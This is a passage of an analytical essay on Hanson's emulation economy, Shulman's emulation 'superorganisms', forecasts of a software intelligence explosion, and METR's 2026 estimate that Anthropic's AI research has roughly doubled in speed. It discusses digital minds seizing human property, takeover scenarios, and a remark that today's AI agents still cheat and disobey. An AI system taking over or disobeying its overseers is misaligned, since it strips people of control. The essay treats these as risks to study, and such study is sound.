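A few such people are enough, because they are the ones who multiply. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out capable people content to live on very little, since they are the most likely to repay the cost of their hardware. Hanson therefore expected digital people's values to shift quickly towards being willing to work hard and treating the end of a copy as no great loss.

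Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) extends this to a whole society. Once about a thousand people have had their brains scanned and compete for jobs, almost all wages fall to within a factor of four of the cost of running a digital person. Most of the pay goes to copies of the thousand most productive people. These copies typically think 1,000 times as fast as humans, live in a few dense, hot cities and work most of the time. Many exist for only a few hours, to finish one task.

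The economy doubles every few weeks, because factories can turn out labour as fast as any other kind of capital. Hanson estimated this pace from the time that present-day factories would need to produce their own mass in new equipment, and from the pattern of past jumps in growth. An economy that doubles every month becomes about 4,000 times as large in a year.

In Hanson's scenario, humans lose their jobs but grow rich if they own shares, land or other assets whose value rises with the economy. People who live on wages alone lose their income, so Hanson recommended that people diversify early and that governments tax digital people rather than ban them. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said that the transition could happen within five years, and that the era "may only last a year or two" before something he could not identify replaced it.

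The economist Bryan Caplan criticised the growth forecast in a debate with Hanson on Econlib (2016). Caplan argued that zoning rules, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would slow growth, and that a faster economy would run into more of them. He put the chance of the economy doubling every month, even if emulation worked, at one in a million at most. Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a city or nation would have strong reasons to remove obstacles if doing so let it dominate the world. One in a million is hard to defend for an economy without precedent, but Caplan is right that the forecast requires removing nearly every bottleneck, including those in building and mining.

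Caplan also questioned how long humans would keep their property. If each generation of digital people had only a 0.5% chance of seizing it, and about 100 generations passed in a calendar year, the chance of a seizure within the year would be:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Hanson answered that he had offered humans only a "reasonable hope". The 0.5% is invented, and the result depends heavily on how fast digital people think. At 1,000 times human speed, 100 generations a year means one every ten subjective years. If each generation lasted 25 subjective years instead, the risk would fall to about 18%. With the same generation length at five times human speed, the risk would be around 0.1%.

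According to the LessWrong memo, emulated brains could practically run at about five times human speed at most on current hardware. Thousands of chips have to finish each step of the simulation and exchange results before any can start the next, and at 100 times human speed a single message between chips would use up all the time available for a step. Hanson assumes specialised hardware that avoids this problem, but nobody has built it.

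Cost matters even more, because digital people can't push down human wages until they are cheaper than humans. At $2 an hour per chip, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, while an experienced office worker costs about $200 an hour. But if 10¹⁵ operations per second were enough, and memory were no obstacle, about 15 chips could run a digital person for $30 an hour. Whether Hanson's economy could start on hardware like today's therefore depends on which row of Sandberg and Bostrom's table is right.

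### Copies that share their values

Hanson's digital people compete with each other, and he thought they would have little reason to unite against humans if the two groups lived and worked together. He compared them to short people, who could try to kill all the tall people but have tall friends and know that some other group might be next. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that copies could become far more united than any human group. He defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

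Such a group would be unusually productive. It could save a worker's state at peak concentration, start a fresh copy from it for every short task, and delete the copy afterwards. It could also teach a million copies in different ways, keep the best student and delete the rest. Workers who feared deletion would resist, but some people might not fear it. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. When wages barely cover the cost of existing, being even modestly more productive would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for hardware.

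The same method produces loyalty. A government could test one saved mind exhaustively, fill its army, police and civil service with copies, and replace each copy after a short time, before its opinions could drift. It could assign one such officer to every resident. Shulman also imagines two powers, each of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would regard this as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could treat the losses like its everyday deletions and use captured resources to replace them.

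This would solve the difficulty in Karnofsky's takeover argument, which needs a vast population to work towards one goal. Shulman also saw benefits. Rival states could let joint teams of copies inspect each other's territory, then reset the inspectors so they carried no secrets home. That might make it possible to enforce a ban on dangerous weapons or stop a ruinous competition between digital people, but it could equally make a dictatorship permanent.

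Hanson was not persuaded. He wrote in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that teams and firms often share values, but nations do so much less, because keeping values aligned gets harder as a group grows. He also argued that copies that adapt to different jobs become different people, and nobody may know how to merge what they have learned. A group that keeps resetting everyone to the same state would innovate less. Contracts could supply most of the benefits anyway, since a person can agree to the terms of a copy's life before making the copy.

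The reply is more convincing for business than for government, because contracts need somebody to enforce them, and a ruler choosing police officers may care more about loyalty than new ideas. Hanson himself accepts in his book that strong central rulers would be more feasible among digital people, partly because a ruler could put short-lived copies into positions of trust.

### Would minds taken from humans be safer?

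If a digital mind is going to take over, a copy of a decent person may seem a better choice than a machine that learned its goals in training. The copy starts with human values, and people have long experience of judging each other's character. Shulman suggested choosing and testing the first digital people carefully so that benevolent ones could shape what followed. In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argued that a world of emulations would not be stable but might help people to build safe AI.

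However, a faithful copy of a human also has human faults, and no human has ever been in its position. Someone who is trustworthy among equals may change after living for subjective centuries, or after realising that they can outvote everyone else by copying themselves. If Hanson is right that lenders and employers would favour people with extreme attitudes to work and death, competition could also soon leave the digital population with values that most humans don't share, even if the first volunteers were admirable. Drugs already change people's personalities, and making a digital person more intelligent would alter their mind far more.

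According to the LessWrong memo, AI may even be easier to trust than an emulation, because researchers can see more of what happens inside a language model and will have spent far more effort on testing it. This argument is less convincing, because the owner of an emulation could also inspect every simulated neuron, and today's AI agents still cheat and disobey despite all that effort. The memo's point about accuracy is stronger, since even a small error in the emulation could spoil the values that made the original person worth copying. A carefully chosen and accurately copied human would probably be a safer ruler than an AI whose goals nobody understood, but only if somebody could also restrict how digital people copied and modified themselves.

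### Why AI will probably come first

Hanson's scenario requires emulation to arrive before human-level AI. In 1994 he assumed that AI would prove very hard. He later asked researchers who had worked on AI for at least 20 years how far their field had come in that time. Hanson recounted in a talk that they typically answered 5–10% of the way to human ability, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, reaching human-level AI would take 200 to 400 years, a forecast he repeated on Fox Business' *Rule Breaker Investing*. The forecast wrongly assumed steady progress. AI agents can already complete some expert research tasks, while researchers have yet to produce a convincing emulation of a worm.

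Money accounts for part of the difference. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Dedicated funding for the field is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, according to the memo, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. Companies can also sell an AI system that does only some of a person's work, whereas an emulation that doesn't quite function has no obvious customers. Sandberg and Bostrom expected large investors to wait for solid demonstrations and a plausible way to make a profit.

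Human-level AI could then speed up emulation, as Karnofsky expected, but the laboratory work would still take time. Neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature. Researchers would want to scan and emulate at least one mouse before destroying a human brain, and preparing the human brain takes several weeks regardless of how many microscopes are available. The memo's most optimistic estimate is about six months in total, assuming about $10 billion of equipment and no failed attempts, but its author thinks more than a year is more likely. AI would keep improving in the meantime, so the first digital people would enter a job market in which AI already did the same work far more cheaply, and Hanson's lawyer would be unable to borrow the money for a copy.

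Spending on the scale of AI investment, or a halt to AI development, could bring emulation forward considerably. The memo's author thinks emulation could matter for the arrival of advanced AI only if governments agreed to a worldwide moratorium and kept it in place for the year or so the work would take. The author sees about a 1% chance that this happens and that emulations would also be useful.

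## AI that improves AI: when progress speeds itself up

A company with millions of AI systems that can do research would probably use many of them to design better AI, which could then join the research. Other technologies also contribute to their own improvement. For example, engineers use computer chips to design new chips. AI could contribute much more because it may come to do nearly all of the research itself.

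AI can speed up its own progress by improving hardware or software. A better chip design helps only after the chips are manufactured and installed, which usually takes years, but better software (training methods, data and code) can be used almost immediately on existing chips. Recent research therefore focuses on a software intelligence explosion, in which software improvements alone accelerate progress while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

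AI can also speed up research without causing an explosion. If it made every researcher twice as productive and then stopped improving, progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the paper *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* in a research note (METR, 2026). The paper focuses on self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up progress even if nobody adds more people, chips or other outside inputs.

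### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, Hanson debated the loop on the blog Overcoming Bias with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to treat advanced AI as a danger. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to improve its own design could go from modest ability to far beyond human ability within weeks or less, inside a single project. He argued that people had improved their tools and institutions for thousands of years with the same kind of brain, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would also get better at making further improvements.

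Hanson cited Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, as a precedent. In the 1960s, Engelbart's laboratory set out to use its own computer tools to build better tools, and he expected the gains to compound. The laboratory was years ahead of its time, but it never left the rest of the industry behind. Hanson thought this was typical, because progress mostly comes from many small innovations in many firms, which trade with and copy each other, so one project is unlikely to get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky replied in a post called *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* that better text editing speeds up a small part of an engineer's day but leaves the engineer's brain, which does the hard part, unchanged.

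Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about AI that also does the hard part. Hanson's point about copying has held up better, since several companies lead the field today.

Yudkowsky also used the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each generation of neutrons produced about 1.0006 times as many in the next, and the reactor's output doubled every two minutes. If the factor had been slightly below 1, the reaction would have died out. The doubling took as long as two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerge several seconds late, which made the reaction slow enough to control. Progress in the AI loop likewise depends on how much each round adds and how long it takes.

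### A model of the loop

Economists have a standard equation for the growth of knowledge, and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, which doubles when new software gets twice as much work out of the same chips. E is research effort, measured in researchers, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. When λ is 1, doubling their number doubles the speed. When it is lower, doubling their number less than doubles the speed, because they get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. When β is 1, a team that has doubled the quality of its software then makes half the percentage progress per month, unless the team grows.

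While humans do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, the researchers are copies of the software they are improving. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many of them, so E is proportional to A. Replacing E with a constant times A gives:

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

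Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^β, because new ideas are harder to find. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. Growth accelerates when r is above 1, continues at a steady percentage when r is exactly 1, and fades when r is below 1.

In their worked example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. For the first one they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements currently take to halve the computing needed for training. Nine doublings then take:

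4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then the software is 512 times as good as at the start, and progress is more than ten times as fast. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

A modest change in the exponents reverses the result. If β stays at 1.01 and λ is 0.81, λ − β is −0.2 and each doubling takes 1.149 times as long as the one before:

4.5 × (1.149⁹ − 1) / (1.149 − 1) ≈ 75 months

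| λ − β | First doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings | Final growth rate compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 4.5 months | 16 days | 17 months | 11 times |
| 0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 40.5 months | the same |
| −0.2 | 4.5 months | 14 months | 75 months | 0.3 times |

Even in the last row, fully automated research makes software 512 times as good in just over six years, which would be remarkable in most industries but not an explosion.

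In all three rows, progress starts at today's pace. If switching from thousands of human researchers to millions of AI ones made progress jump immediately, every time in the table would be shorter. The calculation also ignores shortages of chips or data, which would make the times longer.

### How well anyone knows r

The figures for λ and β are averages of estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, Epoch AI, 2025). The paper studied three fields of AI, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and the growth in software efficiency as the result. The value of r is 1 if doubling the effort doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency.

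The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. But the 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value nine times out of ten, are wide. The interval is 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, so both include values below 1. Only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1.

Papers are a poor measure of effort. Language models rely on a technique called residual connections, which came from work on computer vision, so a count of papers about language misses some of the research behind them. Ho and Whitfill therefore also looked directly at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Spending on computing grew at a rate of 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1 (these are continuous rates, and 1.1 means roughly a tripling each year). Computing gets two-thirds of the weight because it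 accounts for about that share of research spending:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is just below the threshold. It may be too low, because OpenAI also benefits from academic research, where effort has probably grown more slowly.

Other errors could make estimates of r too high or too low. The amount of computing used in AI grew very fast over the same years, and some ideas, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), give large gains when developers have plenty of computing for training but small gains when they don't. With a fixed stock of chips, r could therefore be lower than historical estimates. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise r.

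It also isn't clear what A should measure. The equation treats better software as equivalent to more researchers, but developers mostly want smarter ones. Ho and Whitfill say that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Similarly, one outstanding researcher may achieve something that no number of mediocre ones could. If so, gains in ability would speed up the loop more than the equation implies.

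The value of 1.40 for λ is also suspicious, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, which Ho and Whitfill themselves call unrealistic. They hope that the ratio r is still about right even if λ and β are not. If it is, we can tell whether growth accelerates but not how fast, because the length of each doubling depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, β must be 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

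Finally, economists tested the equation on economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. An AI workforce could do so within months or years, and no historical data cover growth that fast.

### Why progress cannot run to infinity

In the first row of the table, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 19 months. Taken literally, the equation predicts that software quality would become infinite on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Hardly anyone thinks this could happen, and the usual explanation is that physical limits would prevent it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, identifies a problem that arises before those limits are reached.

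The equation assumes that every tiny improvement speeds up the research immediately. In practice, researchers have to finish a better system before it can help them, so progress comes in rounds. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

Suppose each round takes three months and adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the level after each of the first five rounds is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, but the level is still finite at any given date because only a limited number of rounds fit before it. If growth under the same rule were continuous, the level would reach infinity after three months, instead of 2.

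To get to infinity by a fixed date, the rounds themselves must shrink towards zero. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Computers were doubling in speed about every two years. If AI took over the work of designing them, each doubling would also double the speed of the designers, and the next would take half as long:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years only if the rounds shrank fast enough. If they lasted 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total time would grow without limit, so infinitely many doublings would not fit into any finite period.

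Ord proves that growth that happens in rounds reaches a singularity only if all the rounds together take a finite time and the gains add up without limit. Even adding 1 each round is enough if the rounds get shorter fast enough to keep the total time finite. Otherwise, no gain per round is large enough.

Ord's r differs from the r in the estimates above. Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, whereas Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β. Both quantities pass 1 when λ equals β, and in the worked example both are about 1.39 because β is so close to 1. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, λ/β would be 2 and Ord's r would be 1.3.

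Each round of improvement almost certainly has a minimum length. An agent can rewrite the ordinary software around a model in seconds, but a better training method takes months to put into practice, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the whole, so they soon run out of things to improve. Ord thinks growth could plausibly accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, settle into a very fast but steady exponential when they can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

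None of this makes the process safe. Even if AI only sped up research tenfold and the pace then held steady, the world would get a decade of progress every year. The result also makes an explosion harder to recognise from outside. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but nobody could tell from those figures how far it would go. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times.

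### Long training runs

The main training run is the longest unavoidable wait in today's software loop, and it can last three months or more. In the worked example, every doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months.

One new system could bring several doublings at once, which would reduce the effect of a long generation time, but the researchers would be working with old software until it arrived. If improved systems could join the workforce only every three months, and nothing else in the example changed, the nine doublings would take about 27 months instead of 17. A generation time of this length would delay the explosion but not stop it.

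Developers could also avoid some of the wait by continuing to improve a model after its main training run, or by using better methods to reach the same ability with a shorter run. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either approach can go.

### Chips for experiments

If the AI workforce grew a thousandfold while the stock of chips stayed fixed, each AI researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. Whether this would stop progress from speeding itself up depends on how well reasoning can replace trial and error.

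Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more and better thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, the number of experiments eventually limits the rate of progress, however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that with σ above 1, the model's loop still explodes if r is above 1. With σ below 1, it explodes only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, in which case a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

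They then estimated σ from the budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which favours an explosion.

But researchers at these companies may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones. Those models kept growing, so the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even as each unit of computing got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw computing, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

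Neither estimate is strong evidence. They rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing most of the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of large experiments at the same level for every company in every year, and they accept that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. When they calculated the price of computing differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold.

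Even a σ below 1 would leave room for a large acceleration. The researcher Tom Davidson makes this argument in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* If labour and computing start with equal weight, unlimited AI labour on a fixed stock of chips can speed up research by at most:

2^(σ/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.83, the ceiling on the speed-up is 32, close to Davidson's limit of about 30. A thirtyfold speed-up would fit two and a half years of progress into a month, which most people would call an intelligence explosion even though it has a ceiling. With σ at 0.89 the ceiling would be around 300, but at 0.5 it would be only 2. Whether a computing bottleneck would prevent an intelligence explosion therefore depends on how tight the bottleneck is.

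In the case between the two, where σ is exactly 1, extra labour always helps, but it can't make up for the absence of the growth in computing that would normally accompany it. Ho and Whitfill calculate that r would then be a third of their original estimates, which puts all of their central values below 1, the threshold for an explosion.

They propose experiments to settle the matter. A company could give its researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and see how much those with smaller budgets still discover. It could also check how often ideas that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and AI may find better ways to do this. If the predictions became reliable enough, the second of Whitfill and Wu's estimates would matter much less.

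### Data and the problem of keeping score

Models learn from data, and companies have already used much of the text on the internet. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Humans may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are.

Developers increasingly let models produce their own training material. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the model learns from the attempts that succeeded. This works well in mathematics and coding, where checking is quick, but less well in biology, where checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment.

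AI research lies somewhere in between. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, replies to critics. One of them, Cindy Wu, argues that most of the work in AI is turning vague goals into scores that a system can't cheat on, and that nobody has shown how to automate this. Patel answers that good scores already exist. Developers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. They could also train a model only on texts written before 1700 and see how fast it works out general relativity.

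The last of these tests would solve the scoring problem, but it would use up scarce chips because every idea would need a new training run. Scoring a model's predictions of unseen text, however, takes little compute, and developers have used those scores to guide their work for years. Patel's argument is also stronger for AI research than for the economy as a whole, because a general improvement in how models learn tends to raise scores on many tests at once. The transformer, for example, began as a way to improve translation and turned out to be good at writing text and generating images.

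Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, also compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. Ho and Whitfill list such a finding among the things that might make a software explosion less likely. Patel draws the opposite conclusion, because the data improved mainly when researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate more of it with AI, and automated researchers could do this too. The study covers only public data, so it can't show how much AI companies gain from paying experts to write examples.

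### Tasks that resist automation

If people still do 10% of the work at their old speed, research can become at most ten times as fast, by the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. The model assumes that AI does all the work, so this limit doesn't apply.

However, this limit rises as automation advances. When the human share falls from 10% to 1%, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 times to 100 times. Progress can keep accelerating as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for a network of research fields that help each other. Better software speeds up research on hardware, for example, and a richer economy pays for more research of every kind. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, even if no single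 loop is strong enough alone.

In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in the other fields produce a singularity within six years. The date depends on the assumptions, and Ord's result is a reason not to take the singularity literally. The simulation is more useful for showing that a small amount of automation elsewhere can sustain a software feedback loop that would otherwise fade. However, this wider loop also depends on chips and industry, where progress takes longer.

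Nobody has good data on which research tasks AI will take longest to automate, or on how much those tasks will slow the rest of the research. Choosing which questions to study could plausibly take the longest.

### Limits on working in parallel

The standard equation also assumes that, for any λ above zero, adding researchers speeds up progress without limit. Trammell considers this implausible because some steps must wait for the results of others.

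Researchers have to wait to learn from one experiment before they can choose the next, because chips can't try every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, and storing them all with today's technology would take a structure far larger than the observable universe.

Trammell therefore adds a new quantity to the model, which he calls parallelization technology. It covers everything that helps people or machines divide up work and combine the results, such as software for coordinating a team of agents or a simulator that allows many tests to run side by side. At any moment it limits how many researchers can be useful. What happens after full automation depends on how quickly this limit rises:

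- If it rises at least as fast as the research workforce, the usual model holds.
- If it rises faster than the quality of the software but more slowly than the workforce, growth still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Estimates of r can't show which of these will happen. According to Trammell, research in the past was usually short of researchers, not of ways to use them, so the historical record contains little information about the limit. An r above 1 would no longer guarantee a software explosion, though an r below 1 would still rule one out.

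The main reply is that automation could speed up research in ways that don't require more researchers. AI systems could become better at choosing promising ideas, which would reduce the number of experiments that have to run in sequence. Developers could also use better AI to build better tools for coordination. Trammell accepts both points and still expects that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but he objects to how confidently other people predict its date.

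### Thorstad's case against the explosion

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and argues that its best-known philosophical defenders, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, don't provide it. Chalmers, for instance, assumed that a more intelligent system would be better at designing intelligent systems by a similar proportion, which is close to assuming that the self-improvement loop works.

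Thorstad's most concrete argument is that ideas get harder to find. To keep doubling the number of components on a chip every two years or so, the industry in 2014 needed about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. This is a real obstacle, and β is in the equation to represent it. But the same example shows why rising difficulty isn't enough to prevent an explosion. An 18-fold increase is only about four doublings of effort, and in return the industry got around twenty doublings of its product. That implies an r of about 5. (The effort in this case included equipment as well as people, so the figure for labour alone would be lower.)

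Thorstad also argues that intelligence has grown much more slowly than computing power. Computers have become exponentially faster for decades, while the ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line. This comparison depends on the choice of scale. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength, the odds of beating a given opponent, so a straight line in ratings is exponential growth in those odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, which weakens Thorstad's argument but equally weakens any claim to have measured an intelligence explosion.

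His last objections are bottlenecks and physical limits. Supporters of the idea accept that physical limits exist, and Chan and colleagues state that these limits must eventually push r below 1. But an explosion could end well short of perfection and still leave humans far behind. Bottlenecks, particularly the shortage of chips for experiments, are the stronger objection because estimates of their effect range from negligible to almost total.

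Thorstad is right that the claim needs better evidence than its early defenders gave. People who know the newer evidence still disagree, though less than one might expect. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives a software explosion a 10–20% chance within three years, because he doubts that AI could keep finding large improvements with a fixed supply of chips and data. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance above 50%. The weak data are a reason to prefer Erdil's figure, but even a 10% chance within three years would be high for something that could change so much.

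## How much AI research has sped up so far

The estimates of r come from years when people did nearly all AI research. AI companies have since handed much of that work to AI, so their internal records can show whether progress has already sped up. The fullest public study of such records is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

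### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

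METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and clear criteria for success. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

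The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.9 could still be about right for Anthropic.

Anthropic's unreleased models make it much harder to argue that the pace was unchanged apart from a single jump when its Mythos model arrived. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a sceptic could read the evidence that way if it included only the public models.

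A company's progress can speed up because it uses AI, but also because it hires more people, buys more chips or has a run of good ideas. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial rise in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers told METR of "signs of life".

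Readers can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

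METR disclosed other limits on its independence. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

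Still, METR was willing to contradict Anthropic, its host. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and described exceeding 2 as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 means little scientifically, but a doubling caused by AI is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

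### What a 1.7-fold speed-up requires

From METR's figures, the AI Futures Project worked out how much faster progress is because of AI alone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put it at 1.7 times the historical pace. A simple calculation gives the same answer. Progress is 0.9 faster than the old rate of 1, and AI accounts for about 80% of the increase:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

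The result is only as good as the two numbers that go into it. If the 80% is right, METR's other estimates give the following:

| METR's estimate | Total speed-up | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Speeding up progress 1.7-fold takes much more than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive, because progress doesn't depend only on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the difference step by step for a doubling of the pace of progress, and the same steps apply to a 1.7-fold speed-up.

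Better AI comes partly from better software and partly from more computing power in training. Training compute is not growing faster than before, so software has to supply the whole increase in the rate of progress. If each used to supply half of the progress, software's contribution must rise from 0.5 to 1.2 to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, so software has to improve 2.4 times as fast as before. If software used to supply two-thirds, it has to improve about 2.05 times as fast.

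Software progress depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, software progress rises with the square root of their speed. For software to progress 2.05 to 2.4 times as fast, researchers must then work roughly four to six times as fast.

By the same calculation in reverse, a 1.7-fold gain in productivity would make software improve √1.7, or about 1.3, times as fast, and would speed up overall progress by only 15–20%.

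Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to double the pace of progress. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need ever more help just to keep up the new pace. Cotra therefore suggests that the speed-up needed today may be about ten times. Researchers would have to do everything that much faster, including thinking, reading and talking. Giving each of them nine assistants would achieve less, because the assistants would need instructions and would get in each other's way.

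Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, which fits surprisingly well. But this reasoning assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, the case in which σ is 1 in the growth model. If experiments matter more, researchers would have to be faster still to produce the 1.7. And if σ were as low as 0.5, no amount of extra labour could more than double the pace of software progress, so the 1.7 would be hard to explain. Either the shortage of chips for experiments is less severe than the more pessimistic estimates imply, or AI's contribution is smaller than METR thinks.

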